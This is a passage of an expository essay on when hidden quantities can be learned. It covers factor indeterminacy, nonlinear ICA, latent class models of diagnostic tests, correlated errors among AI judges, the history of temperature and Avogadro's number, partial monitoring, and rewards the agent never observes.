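where the loading λ_j is the correlation between the test and g, and e_j is whatever else affects that test alone. Results and abilities are on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

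Suppose three tests each have a loading of 0.5 on g. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.25, and a researcher with enough pupils can work out the loadings from these correlations. The best estimate of a pupil's g is a weighted sum of the three results, ĝ. If ρ is the correlation between ĝ and g, then ρ² is 0.5, so the tests account for half of the variation in g.

Something has to supply the other half, and the model barely restricts what it is. Let s be any variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is unrelated to the test results, such as the output of a random number generator. Now construct two sets of scores:

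g₁ = ĝ + √(1 − ρ²) × s

g₂ = ĝ − √(1 − ρ²) × s

Both g₁ and g₂ have a variance of 1, and both are related to the three tests exactly as Spearman's model requires. Their correlation is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1. Louis Guttman proposed this figure in 1955 as a measure of the problem, because no two valid sets of scores can have a lower correlation. When ρ² is 0.5, the correlation is zero, and if s follows a bell curve, a pupil in the top half on g₁ has an even chance of being in the bottom half on g₂.

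More pupils don't help, but more tests do. If every test has a loading of 0.5, the figures are as follows.

| Number of tests | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests that estimated scores should share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and that 80% or 90% is more reasonable. The 50% minimum is very lenient, because at that level two valid sets of scores can be unrelated.

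Psychologists have argued about how to interpret this for almost a century. The statistician Carel Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, traces the dispute to Edwin Wilson, who reviewed Spearman's 1927 book and pointed out that more than one variable could serve as g. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew replied that g is a random variable whose value the tests leave uncertain. On this view, researchers should report the uncertainty and carry on. Michael Maraun rejected that answer in 1996 because many different variables satisfy the definition of the factor. His paper drew sharply conflicting commentaries.

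Others have argued that the problem would disappear if the three tests were a sample from an endless supply of similar ones. In *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994), Steiger said this happens in a "factor analytic never-never land" and complained that defenders of the idea assume that tests not yet written will measure the same factor. Stanley Mulaik had suggested checking this by adding new tests in study after study. Steiger answered that even the largest study determines the factor only as well as its own tests do. And if the new tests disagree with the old ones, the researcher can always say that the new ones came from the wrong domain.

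Both camps accept the algebra, and their views lead to much the same advice for a school deciding about one pupil. In Bartholomew's terms, the pupil's g has a standard deviation of 1 before the tests and 0.71 after three of them, so the school shouldn't rely heavily on the estimate. The disagreement matters more when a researcher wants to say what g is. The same loadings are compatible with sets of scores that rank pupils quite differently, so they don't determine which set ranks pupils by general ability.

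Peeters agrees with Maraun that reporting the uncertainty doesn't remove the problem, but proves that the problem disappears if the number of measurements per person grows without limit and enough of them depend on each factor. This makes the model promising for data with hundreds or thousands of variables, and perhaps unsuitable for an ordinary behavioural survey. The proof assumes that each new measurement fits the model, so Steiger's objection still applies wherever researchers have no independent reason to believe this assumption.

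### Hidden factors in pictures

Spearman's model assumes that hidden factors simply add up to produce the observations. In pictures, the factors combine in more complicated ways, because the brightness of one pixel depends jointly on an object's position, size and colour. AI researchers have long hoped that neural networks could learn to separate such factors from unlabelled pictures alone.

Part of the theory comes from independent component analysis, which recovers independent sources from mixtures of them, as when several microphones record several people talking at once. If each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices (linear mixing), the sources are identifiable except for their order and scale. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives the main condition, which is that at most one source may follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

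Data can leave hidden quantities undetermined when those quantities follow bell curves. Suppose a computer draws rectangles by picking the logarithms of the width and height independently from the same bell curve. The sum of the two logarithms is the logarithm of the area, and their difference is the logarithm of the elongation, the ratio of width to height. Because the sum and difference of two independent bell-curve variables with equal spread are also independent, someone who sees only the drawings could suppose that the computer picks an area and an elongation independently instead. Both accounts give every possible collection of drawings the same probability.

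In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, including a nonlinear one, then infinitely many sets of independent components fit the data, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) recounts. This is true even if no source follows a bell curve, because one can stretch each source until it does, rotate the results as in the rectangle example, and undo the stretching.

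Interest in the problem revived in the 2010s, when researchers trained networks to produce disentangled representations, in which a change to one underlying factor changes only one of the numbers in the network's description of a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Suppose a computer produces the same drawings of rectangles whether it picks widths and heights or areas and elongations. A network that describes the rectangles by width and height is disentangled in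 the first case but entangled in the second, because changing only the area alters both of the network's numbers.

Real pictures might still have some structure that steers networks towards the right factors, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of artificial or simple images. They tried each method with six strengths of its penalty on entangled representations, and ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

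On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones.

A researcher who trains many models to get around this still has to pick the best one, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do that without labels. Measures that don't need labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its images, showed no clear correlation with the true scores. The team also chose settings on one set of images, where the factors were known, and used them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59.3% of the time. When the measure of success changed as well, the figure was 54.9%, little better than chance.

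The experiment tested methods from 2017 and 2018 on simple images, so it can't rule out that some method will work on photographs. The theorem doesn't depend on the method, and Locatello and colleagues stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that it holds even with infinite data. They also allow that some networks may naturally favour the right solution on some data.

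Since then, researchers have mostly looked for assumptions strong enough to make the factors identifiable but weak enough to be believable. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) lists several approaches, including limiting the kinds of mixing allowed, assuming that each factor affects only a few observations, and using an extra observed variable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves that such a variable makes the factors identifiable, apart from a rescaling of each one, if it affects their distributions strongly and in sufficiently different ways. Suppose the rectangles come in two labelled batches, and widths vary more than heights in the second. Width and height are still independent in both batches, but area and elongation are now correlated in the second, which counts against the computer picking area and elongation independently.

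The rectangles' label helps only if width and height are independent in both batches. More recent work drops that requirement and allows hidden factors to cause one another, but it needs other assumptions. According to *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), identifying such factors is still impossible without assumptions, and many existing results rely on assumptions about interventions that may be too restrictive in practice. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) guarantees only near-identifiability, in which a network recovers the hidden structure up to a limited error, under conditions that include bounds on how sharply the network's output can change.

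## What makes a hidden quantity learnable

The clinic with one test could never learn how common the disease was, but an agent can sometimes correct its estimate of a hidden quantity without observing it. If the clinic gives everyone three tests whose errors are unrelated, it can work out the prevalence of the disease and the accuracy of all three tests without finding out who was ill.

### Three imperfect raters

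To illustrate the calculation, suppose three doctors take the place of the tests. They all read the same large set of chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and nobody ever finds out which half. Each doctor is as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones. Their errors are also conditionally independent, meaning that for a patient whose true condition is given, one doctor's mistake doesn't change the probability that another doctor makes one.

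Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

c₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The hospital can observe c₁₂ but neither accuracy. A third doctor adds two more such products, and the hospital can combine all three so that everything except the first doctor's accuracy cancels:

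(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Say doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the X-rays, doctors 1 and 3 on 66%, and doctors 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For doctor 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 is 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for doctor 2 and 70% for doctor 3. If the hospital had believed that doctor 3 was the most accurate, it could have used the agreement rates to find its mistake.

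The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Doctors who were wrong that often would agree with each other exactly as often, so the hospital has to know from another source that its doctors do better than chance. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this calculation to label training data for AI systems. For example, an analyst looking for television interviews with Bernie Sanders can combine face recognition, a caption search and other rough rules, and estimate each one's accuracy without labelling any footage by hand.

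Real tests often differ in how well they detect illness and how well they clear healthy people. Three tests then leave seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. They also supply seven independent figures, because the shares of the eight possible combinations of results must add up to 100%. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) builds on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that many models of this kind are identifiable, apart from swapped labels, for all but a negligible set of parameter values. A doctor who guesses at random is one exception, because c₁₃ and c₂₃ are then both zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

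Counting unknowns isn't always enough to tell whether a model can be learned. Allman and colleagues mention a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no measurements. The measurements supply 15 independent figures and the model has only 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many values of those unknowns fit the same data. Their results also require the researcher to know how many hidden classes there are.

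*Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* analysed 93 samples from infected wounds. With only two tests, the accuracy estimates depended on where the computer began its search, so the researchers did not interpret them. Adding a third test, the Gram stain, let them estimate the accuracy of all three.

### Two tests in two populations

A clinic with only two tests can estimate their error rates without knowing who has the disease by testing a second group of patients. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, consider two tests with conditionally independent errors, given to two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three independent figures: the share positive on both tests, on the first alone and on the second alone. That makes six figures for six unknowns (two prevalences, two sensitivities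 and two specificities), as long as each test is equally accurate in both populations. If the prevalences were the same, the second population would add no new information.

Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Researchers in the sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these cases and the Tine test 3.3%.

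The match is encouraging, but it checks only part of the model. The 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, so the match can't show whether the tests work equally well on schoolchildren with milder disease. Hui and Walter thought it was reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both of their tests were skin tests on the arm, and a patient whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both.

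Others have used the method on criminal trials, where no definitive test of the truth exists. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an analysis of 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, with data on both the jury's verdict and the one the judge would have given. Treating the two crimes as two populations, Gastwirth and Sinclair estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted only 1%. They also estimated that judges would have convicted none of the innocent, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so that estimate is nearly worthless. Judge and jury also hear the same witnesses, so the same false testimony can mislead both.

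### When raters share their errors

Suppose the doctor example now has four doctors. Doctors 1 and 2 agree on 86% of the X-rays, and every other pair agrees on 68%. If all their errors were independent, c₁₂c₃₄ would equal c₁₃c₂₄, but the first product is 0.26 and the second is 0.13. Some of the doctors must share errors, perhaps because they trained together, and at least two explanations fit these agreement rates.

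| | Accuracy of doctors 1 and 2 | Accuracy of doctors 3 and 4 | Pair with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 80% | 80% | 1 and 2 |
| Account B | 92% | 71% | 3 and 4 |

Both accounts give the same probability to every possible combination of the four doctors' answers, so more X-rays will never show which account is true. A hospital that believed account B when account A was true would trust doctors 1 and 2 because their shared mistakes make them agree more often. With only doctors 1, 2 and 3, the hospital would have had no warning, because accuracies of 92%, 92% and 71% with independent errors fit their answers perfectly.

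*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that this is a general problem with estimating the accuracy of medical tests without knowing patients' true conditions. Researchers had tried to model the errors that tests share. Albert and Dodd found that if a model misdescribes how the errors are related, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased. With only a few tests, the usual measures of fit may not reveal which model is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic worm disease schistosomiasis, reports that even ten tests are typically too few to distinguish two common forms of dependence between errors.

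Shared errors are common because tests often work in similar ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives as examples tests that measure the same substance in the body and mild cases that every test tends to miss. Spencer collects results from two studies in which researchers estimated error rates from agreement alone and could then compare them with a trusted record. In the first, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the second, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about bad grades, and the registrar had their transcripts. The table gives figures for one hearing test and one of the questions.

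| | Estimated from agreement | Checked against the record |
|---|---|---|
| People with normal hearing whom the test flagged | 13% | 40% |
| People with impaired hearing whom the test missed | 16% | 34% |
| Share of people with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Graduates with a D or F who did not report it | 2% | 26% |

In the last row, someone who has forgotten a D, or would rather not mention it, will probably leave it out however the question is worded. The three answers then agree, and the calculation treats their agreement as accuracy. It therefore estimates how well each question detects graduates who admit to a bad grade, rather than graduates who got one. Spencer explains that, under widely applicable conditions, the true error rates are at least as high as the estimated ones, so these methods tend to make the tests look more accurate than they are. Pepe and Janes (2007) write in *Insights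 into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* that the closed-form estimates for three tests "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

AI systems that judge the answers of other AI systems have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent judges among k judges with an average correlation of r is

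k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which comes to 2.2 here. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Better judges don't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies. The models were right 91–93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each judge is right 92% of the time, the three-rater formula would estimate their accuracy at about 97%, and so underestimate their error rate by more than half.

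The most reliable remedy is to find out the truth for some cases. Suppose the hospital picks 200 of its X-rays at random and orders further tests that settle who had pneumonia. Doctor 1 should be right on about 160 of them under account A and 185 under account B, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Albert and Dodd studied this approach in later work, and NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarizes the result as showing that even a small percentage of cases with a known truth makes the estimates insensitive to assumptions about shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend the same for AI judges, as does *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. The checked cases need to resemble the rest, though.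 A hospital that orders further tests only for its sickest patients learns how well its doctors recognise severe pneumonia, but not how well they recognise milder cases.

### Changing the conditions

Hui and Walter's second population works because the prevalence differs there while the tests stay the same. The labelled batches of rectangles, which helped to tell width and height from area and elongation, work similarly. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) shows that if n hidden factors are independent of one another within each batch, and k numbers describe how each factor's distribution changes between batches, then nk + 1 batches suffice, provided the changes are different enough from one another. For example, if only the spreads of the widths and heights change, n is 2 and k is 1, so three batches are enough.

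The kind of change matters as well as the number of batches. If the average width and height shift while their spreads stay fixed, area and elongation remain independent in every batch, so the data still can't distinguish the two accounts. In a simulation with five hidden signals and 40 labelled segments of data, Khemakhem and colleagues recovered signals whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while three methods that ignored the labels failed. They first claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, such as counts, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in its proof. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* adds that such guarantees apply only as the data grow without limit, so they don't establish how much data is enough.

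When hidden factors influence one another, interventions that change a factor directly can replace the assumption that the factors are independent. Suppose tall rectangles tend to be wide, and a programmer changes the height setting but not the width setting. Someone who compares the drawings before and after, and knows that only one factor changed, can rule out area and elongation as the pair of hidden factors because both changed.

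*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews work on identifying hidden factors from interventions. Brehmer and colleagues showed in 2022 that pairs of observations from before and after an intervention can identify the hidden factors and how they affect one another, even if the interventions are random and nobody knows which factor each one changed. In 2023, Buchholz and colleagues did this without pairs, but had to assume that the factors affect one another linearly, with Gaussian noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues then relaxed the linearity assumption and worked out what remains undetermined.

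*Beyond identifiability* (2026) notes that when each intervention changes a single factor, the number of environments has to grow at least in proportion to the number of factors. Interventions on several factors at once could in principle require far fewer environments, but their effects are harder to untangle. These results also typically require that someone who knows how the picture was made can recover the hidden factors from it, so they don't help with Kosoy's Flying Spaghetti Monster.

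### Temperature without a standard

Scientists have sometimes had to measure a quantity whose true value was known in only a few cases. Suppose someone fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between into 100 equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang. To find out which is right, one would have to know how each liquid expands as it gets hotter, and learning that would require a thermometer that was already accurate. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

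A situation can have only one temperature, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings in it, at least one is wrong. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault used this principle to test each type of thermometer, comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. He found that those filled with air were the most consistent, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The comparison could rule out a type of thermometer, but it couldn't prove that one was right. If air expands slightly faster at high temperatures, every air thermometer will be wrong by the same amount, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

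The problem was worse at temperatures that melted or boiled the usual instruments. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much a piece of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air, and got much lower figures. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes on a later chapter, says the critics' methods were as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." The agreement was a strength because cooling and the expansion of air are different processes, and there was no obvious reason for both methods to be wrong in the same way.

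Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast describes it, scientists start from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it. People first judged heat by touch, and trusted early thermometers because their readings roughly agreed with touch. They could then use the thermometers to show that touch was unreliable, since the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

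### Counting molecules

People can at least feel heat. At the start of the 20th century nobody could see a molecule, and some scientists doubted that physics needed them. van Fraassen (2009), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, follows the attempts to measure Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. (The modern value is about 6.02 × 10²³.) Several equations connected N to other quantities. For example, if e is the smallest electric charge and F is the charge that passes when a current breaks down a standard amount of hydrochloric acid, then

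Ne = F

Chemists could measure F, but they knew neither N nor e. The equations shared unknowns, so a good measurement of one would let chemists calculate the others.

The French physicist Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's number, N, from Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. He assumed that a grain visible under a microscope behaves like a very large molecule, so that the grains thin out with height as air does. How quickly they thin out depends on N, so he could calculate it by counting grains at different heights. He then tested Einstein's theory of the grains' motion and got about the same value for N.

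These two estimates are less independent than they look, because both assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule. Perrin admitted he couldn't assert this "without hesitation", and if it were false, both estimates could be wrong for the same reason. The agreement with estimates from the decay of radium is better evidence, because radioactivity doesn't depend on how grains move in a liquid. Perrin wrote that such an agreement revealed a profound connection between phenomena that had seemed completely independent.

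Van Fraassen disagrees with the many philosophers who take Perrin's work as proof that molecules exist. He defends constructive empiricism, which, according to *Constructive Empiricism*, takes a theory's claims about unobservable things literally but doesn't require anyone to believe them. As Perrin pointed out, setting the formula for N (Avogadro's number) from Brownian motion equal to the formula from radium eliminates N. This leaves a relation between observable quantities, which the experiments test. Van Fraassen adds that counting grains measures N only for someone who already accepts the theory of molecules. In his view, Perrin's achievement was to tie every important quantity in the theory to measurements that agreed. This isn't circular, since the measurements could have disagreed, as earlier ones had.

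Realists reply that such agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules. Penelope Maddy also argues that scientists already thought atomic theory fitted the observations before Perrin, so his results must have persuaded them that atoms are real. Van Fraassen answers that the theory did not fit. Its simplest form, for instance, gave 1.67 for a ratio of a gas's heat capacities that experiments put at 1.4. He is right about the history, but this doesn't explain the agreement. He also concedes that even claiming a theory fits all observable events, everywhere and at all times, goes far beyond the evidence.

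Bayes' rule shows how far each side is right. Suppose a physicist in 1900 assigns a probability of 0.4 to molecules, 0.5 to continuous matter, and 0.1 to a world without molecules in which everything observable happens exactly as if they existed. If Perrin's results rule out continuous matter, the probability of molecules rises to 0.8 and that of the "as if" world to 0.2. The experiments have doubled the physicist's confidence in molecules, as the realist says they should. But molecules were already four times as probable as the "as if" world before the experiments, and no experiment will change that ratio.

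## Choosing well when the payoff is never seen

The clinic with one imperfect test can't work out how common the disease is, but it can still find out which of two prevention programmes works better. Suppose it assigns each village to programme A or programme B at random. Afterwards, 30% of people test positive in the A villages and 24% in the B villages. Rearranging the formula for the share of positive tests gives

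share positive = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the test does better than chance, the last bracket is positive, so fewer positive tests mean less disease, as long as the test is equally accurate in all the villages. The prevalence could be 30% with A and 24% with B, or 20% and 12%, or 50% and 40%, depending on how accurate the test is. B is better in all three cases, so the clinic can choose it without knowing which is true. The clinic would need to know more only if B were more expensive, because whether B is worth the extra money might depend on whether it prevents 6, 8 or 10 cases per 100 people.

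### A table of losses and a table of signals

Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of repeated choices with limited feedback. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes each such problem, called a game, by two tables. For each action and outcome, the loss table L gives the learner's loss and the signal table H gives the signal it sees. The learner knows both tables. In each round, the learner picks an action while the environment picks an outcome. The learner then sees the signal, but not the outcome or the loss.

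*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an orchard that must either sell each apple or taste it. The orchard loses one point if it sells a rotten apple, and also if it tastes a healthy one, since nobody will buy a tasted apple.

| Action | Loss if rotten | Loss if healthy | Signal if rotten | Signal if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
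| Sell | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Taste | 0 | 1 | "rotten" | "healthy" |

The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have done best if used in every round. Suppose each rotten apple added another five points to the loss whether the orchard sold it or tasted it. Both totals would rise by the same amount, so the regret would not change. The learner therefore needs to estimate only the differences between its actions' losses.

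A game is globally observable if the signals are enough to estimate all these differences. In symbols, for every two actions a and b there must be functions f_k, one for each action k, such that for every outcome j

L(a, j) − L(b, j) = Σ f_k(H(k, j))

where the sum runs over all the actions. In the orchard, selling costs one point more than tasting if the apple is rotten and one point less if it is healthy. Tasting reveals which it is, so f_taste is 1 for "rotten" and −1 for "healthy", and f_sell is zero. The orchard can taste some apples at random and average these numbers to estimate how much worse selling is than tasting.

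The condition can fail even when the learner always knows which action would have been better. Bartók and colleagues describe a game with six outcomes, in which action 1 loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points and action 2 loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The signals distinguish the first four outcomes but are the same for the fifth and sixth. Action 2 is better by three points under the fifth outcome and by five under the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs in 45% of rounds and the ambiguous signal appears in the other 55%. If the signal always means the fifth outcome, action 1 loses 3.2 points a round on average and action 2 loses 3.8. If it always means the sixth, action 1 loses 3.75 and action 2 loses 3.25. The learner will never find out which action is better overall, because it can't tell from the signal whether action 2 was better by three points or five.

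### Four rates of regret

Bartók and colleagues show that games with finitely many actions and outcomes fall into four classes, according to how fast the best possible learner's worst-case regret grows.

| Class | Condition | Growth of regret over T rounds | Size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always at least as good as the others | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | 1,000 |
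| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, which differ from game to game, and logarithmic factors. In easy and hard games, average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but in hopeless games it need not shrink.

Two actions are neighbours if a slight change in how often each outcome occurs can switch the best choice directly from one to the other. A game is locally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in payoff between any two neighbours from the signals those two actions produce, or from the signals of other actions that are equally good whenever the two are tied for best.

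Apple tasting is an easy game. If a share p of the apples is rotten, selling loses p points per apple on average and tasting loses 1 − p. When p is close to one half, it takes many tastings to find out which action is better, but each loses at most slightly more than a sale would on average. When p is far from one half, the wrong action loses much more per apple, but a few tastings are enough to identify the better one.

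A spam filter that gets feedback only by asking for it is in a worse position. In a game called label-efficient prediction, the filter loses a point for each email it misclassifies and a point each time it asks the user for the correct label. If half the emails are spam, guessing loses half a point on average and asking loses a whole point, so asking loses more than guessing even when the label would be most useful.

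A rough calculation shows where T^(2/3) comes from. If the filter asks about n emails, it pays about n points, and its estimate of the share of spam is off by about 1/√n. An error of that size can cost it about 1/√n points on each of T emails, so the total is roughly

n + T/√n

With a million emails, asking about 1,000 of them loses about 33,000 points in total, asking about 10,000 of them, which is T^(2/3), loses 20,000, and asking about 100,000 of them loses about 103,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 2006 that no strategy achieves a better rate in the worst case.

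Surprisingly, no finite game has a regret that grows at a rate between these, such as T^0.6 or T^0.9. Bartók and colleagues left out some games with duplicate or barely useful actions when an adversary picks the outcomes. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2019) covered those games and corrected errors in earlier proofs. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the easy and hard classes to problems where each action's reward is a weighted sum of hidden numbers.

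### A reward that never shows

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a simple example in which learning is impossible. A machine has two buttons and a screen that always shows the same picture. Under one hypothesis, the left button puts the world in a state worth 1 and the right button puts it in a state worth 0. Under the other, the values are swapped. The world starts in a state worth ½, and no press does permanent damage, because the next press can undo it. The learner still can't find out which button to press, because both hypotheses predict the same picture forever.

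Suppose the learner thinks the hypotheses are equally likely and discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward that is n rounds away by γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1. Whatever it does, it expects a total of

½ × 1/(1 − γ)

while an agent that knew the right button would get

½ + γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99, these come to 50 and 99.5, so the regret is 49.5. A more patient learner, with γ closer to 1, loses more in total and still gets only about half of what it could have had.

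The learner can replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given everything it has seen, and can calculate that value in every round. This doesn't change the expected total for any way of behaving, because averaging the expected values gives the overall average, so the best actions stay the same.

The replacement does, however, reduce the learner's regret from 49.5 to zero, even though the learner hasn't learned anything. The expected reward is always ½, so even an agent that knew the right button would now get a total of 50. As Kosoy puts it, this agent knows how the world behaves but "still pretends not to know" when it calculates the reward. A charity that judged its past grants only by its own estimates of lives saved could make the same mistake and conclude that it couldn't have done better, even if the estimates were badly wrong.

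### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy solves this by defining rewards in terms of what the agent could observe. An instrumental state gives the probability of every future observation under every course of action the agent might take. Two states that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state. The two worlds behind the unchanging screen therefore share an instrumental state, so a reward defined on instrumental states can't be 1 in one world and 0 in the other.

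An instrumental reward function gives each instrumental state μ a value R(μ). The function must be continuous, which limits how much the reward can depend on observations in the very distant future. It must also be affine, which means a state that behaves like a fifty-fifty mixture of two others is worth the average of their values. No experiment could distinguish such a state from a coin toss between the two, so any other value would make the reward depend on something unobservable.

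Kosoy then proves that these are exactly the rewards an experiment can estimate. An experiment here is a rule for choosing actions that is certain to stop eventually. Write h for the record of actions and observations it produces, and r(h) for a bounded score calculated from that record. Every experiment and score define an instrumental reward function

R(μ) = E[r(h)]

where E is the average over the records that the experiment could produce from μ. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 comes from some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that a single result may be wrong but the average over many repetitions is right.

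The experiment estimates the reward of the state that existed when it began. This matters for Clippy's shuttered box because opening the shutter shows whether there is a paperclip inside and then ruins it. Kosoy also puts a few mice in the box, so pulling the same levers doesn't always produce the same result. Suppose one sequence of levers makes a paperclip 70% of the time and another 60% of the time. Clippy would have to look about 200 times after each sequence to be fairly confident which was better, and each look would ruin any paperclip inside. Once it knows, it should usually keep the shutter closed and make paperclips it never sees.

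This is the same problem the spam filter had, and regret grows at a similar rate. Kosoy proves that the average regret per round can shrink roughly like the cube root of 1 − γ as γ approaches 1, apart from a logarithmic factor. If T is the number of rounds that matter to the agent, roughly 1/(1 − γ), then total regret grows like T^(2/3). The corresponding bound for visible rewards is √T.

The proof covers only agents that can tell which state they are in but may not know what that state is worth, like the robot that sees gold and silver balls without knowing which metal is heavier. It also assumes that experiments take a limited time on average and that no mistake is irreversible. The theorem about estimation doesn't need these assumptions, but it guarantees only that a suitable experiment exists. Alice could in principle fly to Malawi and take part in a trial of bed nets, but the trial might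 cost more than she has available to give.

### Paying to see a reward

An agent that sees its reward only when it pays a fixed fee has to decide when the fee is worth paying. Krueger and colleagues call this problem active reinforcement learning. Suppose an action is worth either +1 every time or −1 every time, with equal probability, and doing nothing is worth 0. Trying the action once and paying a fee of 0.2 to see the result costs 0.2 on average, because the action's expected value is zero. If ten rounds remain after that, the agent has an even chance of gaining ten points, so it should pay. In the last round it shouldn't, because there are no decisions left to improve.

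Paying a fee isn't always enough to see the reward, because a supervisor may have gone home or a room may have no sensor. Parisi and colleagues introduced Monitored Markov decision processes for such cases in 2024. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions, moves between states and receives rewards. The monitored version adds a monitor, with its own states and actions, that determines whether the agent sees each reward. For example, the agent might have to press a button to switch the monitor on. The agent's goal is to maximize all the rewards, including those it doesn't see. Parisi and colleagues assume that the monitor either reveals the true reward or hides it, which rules out false readings such as those from a covered dirt sensor.

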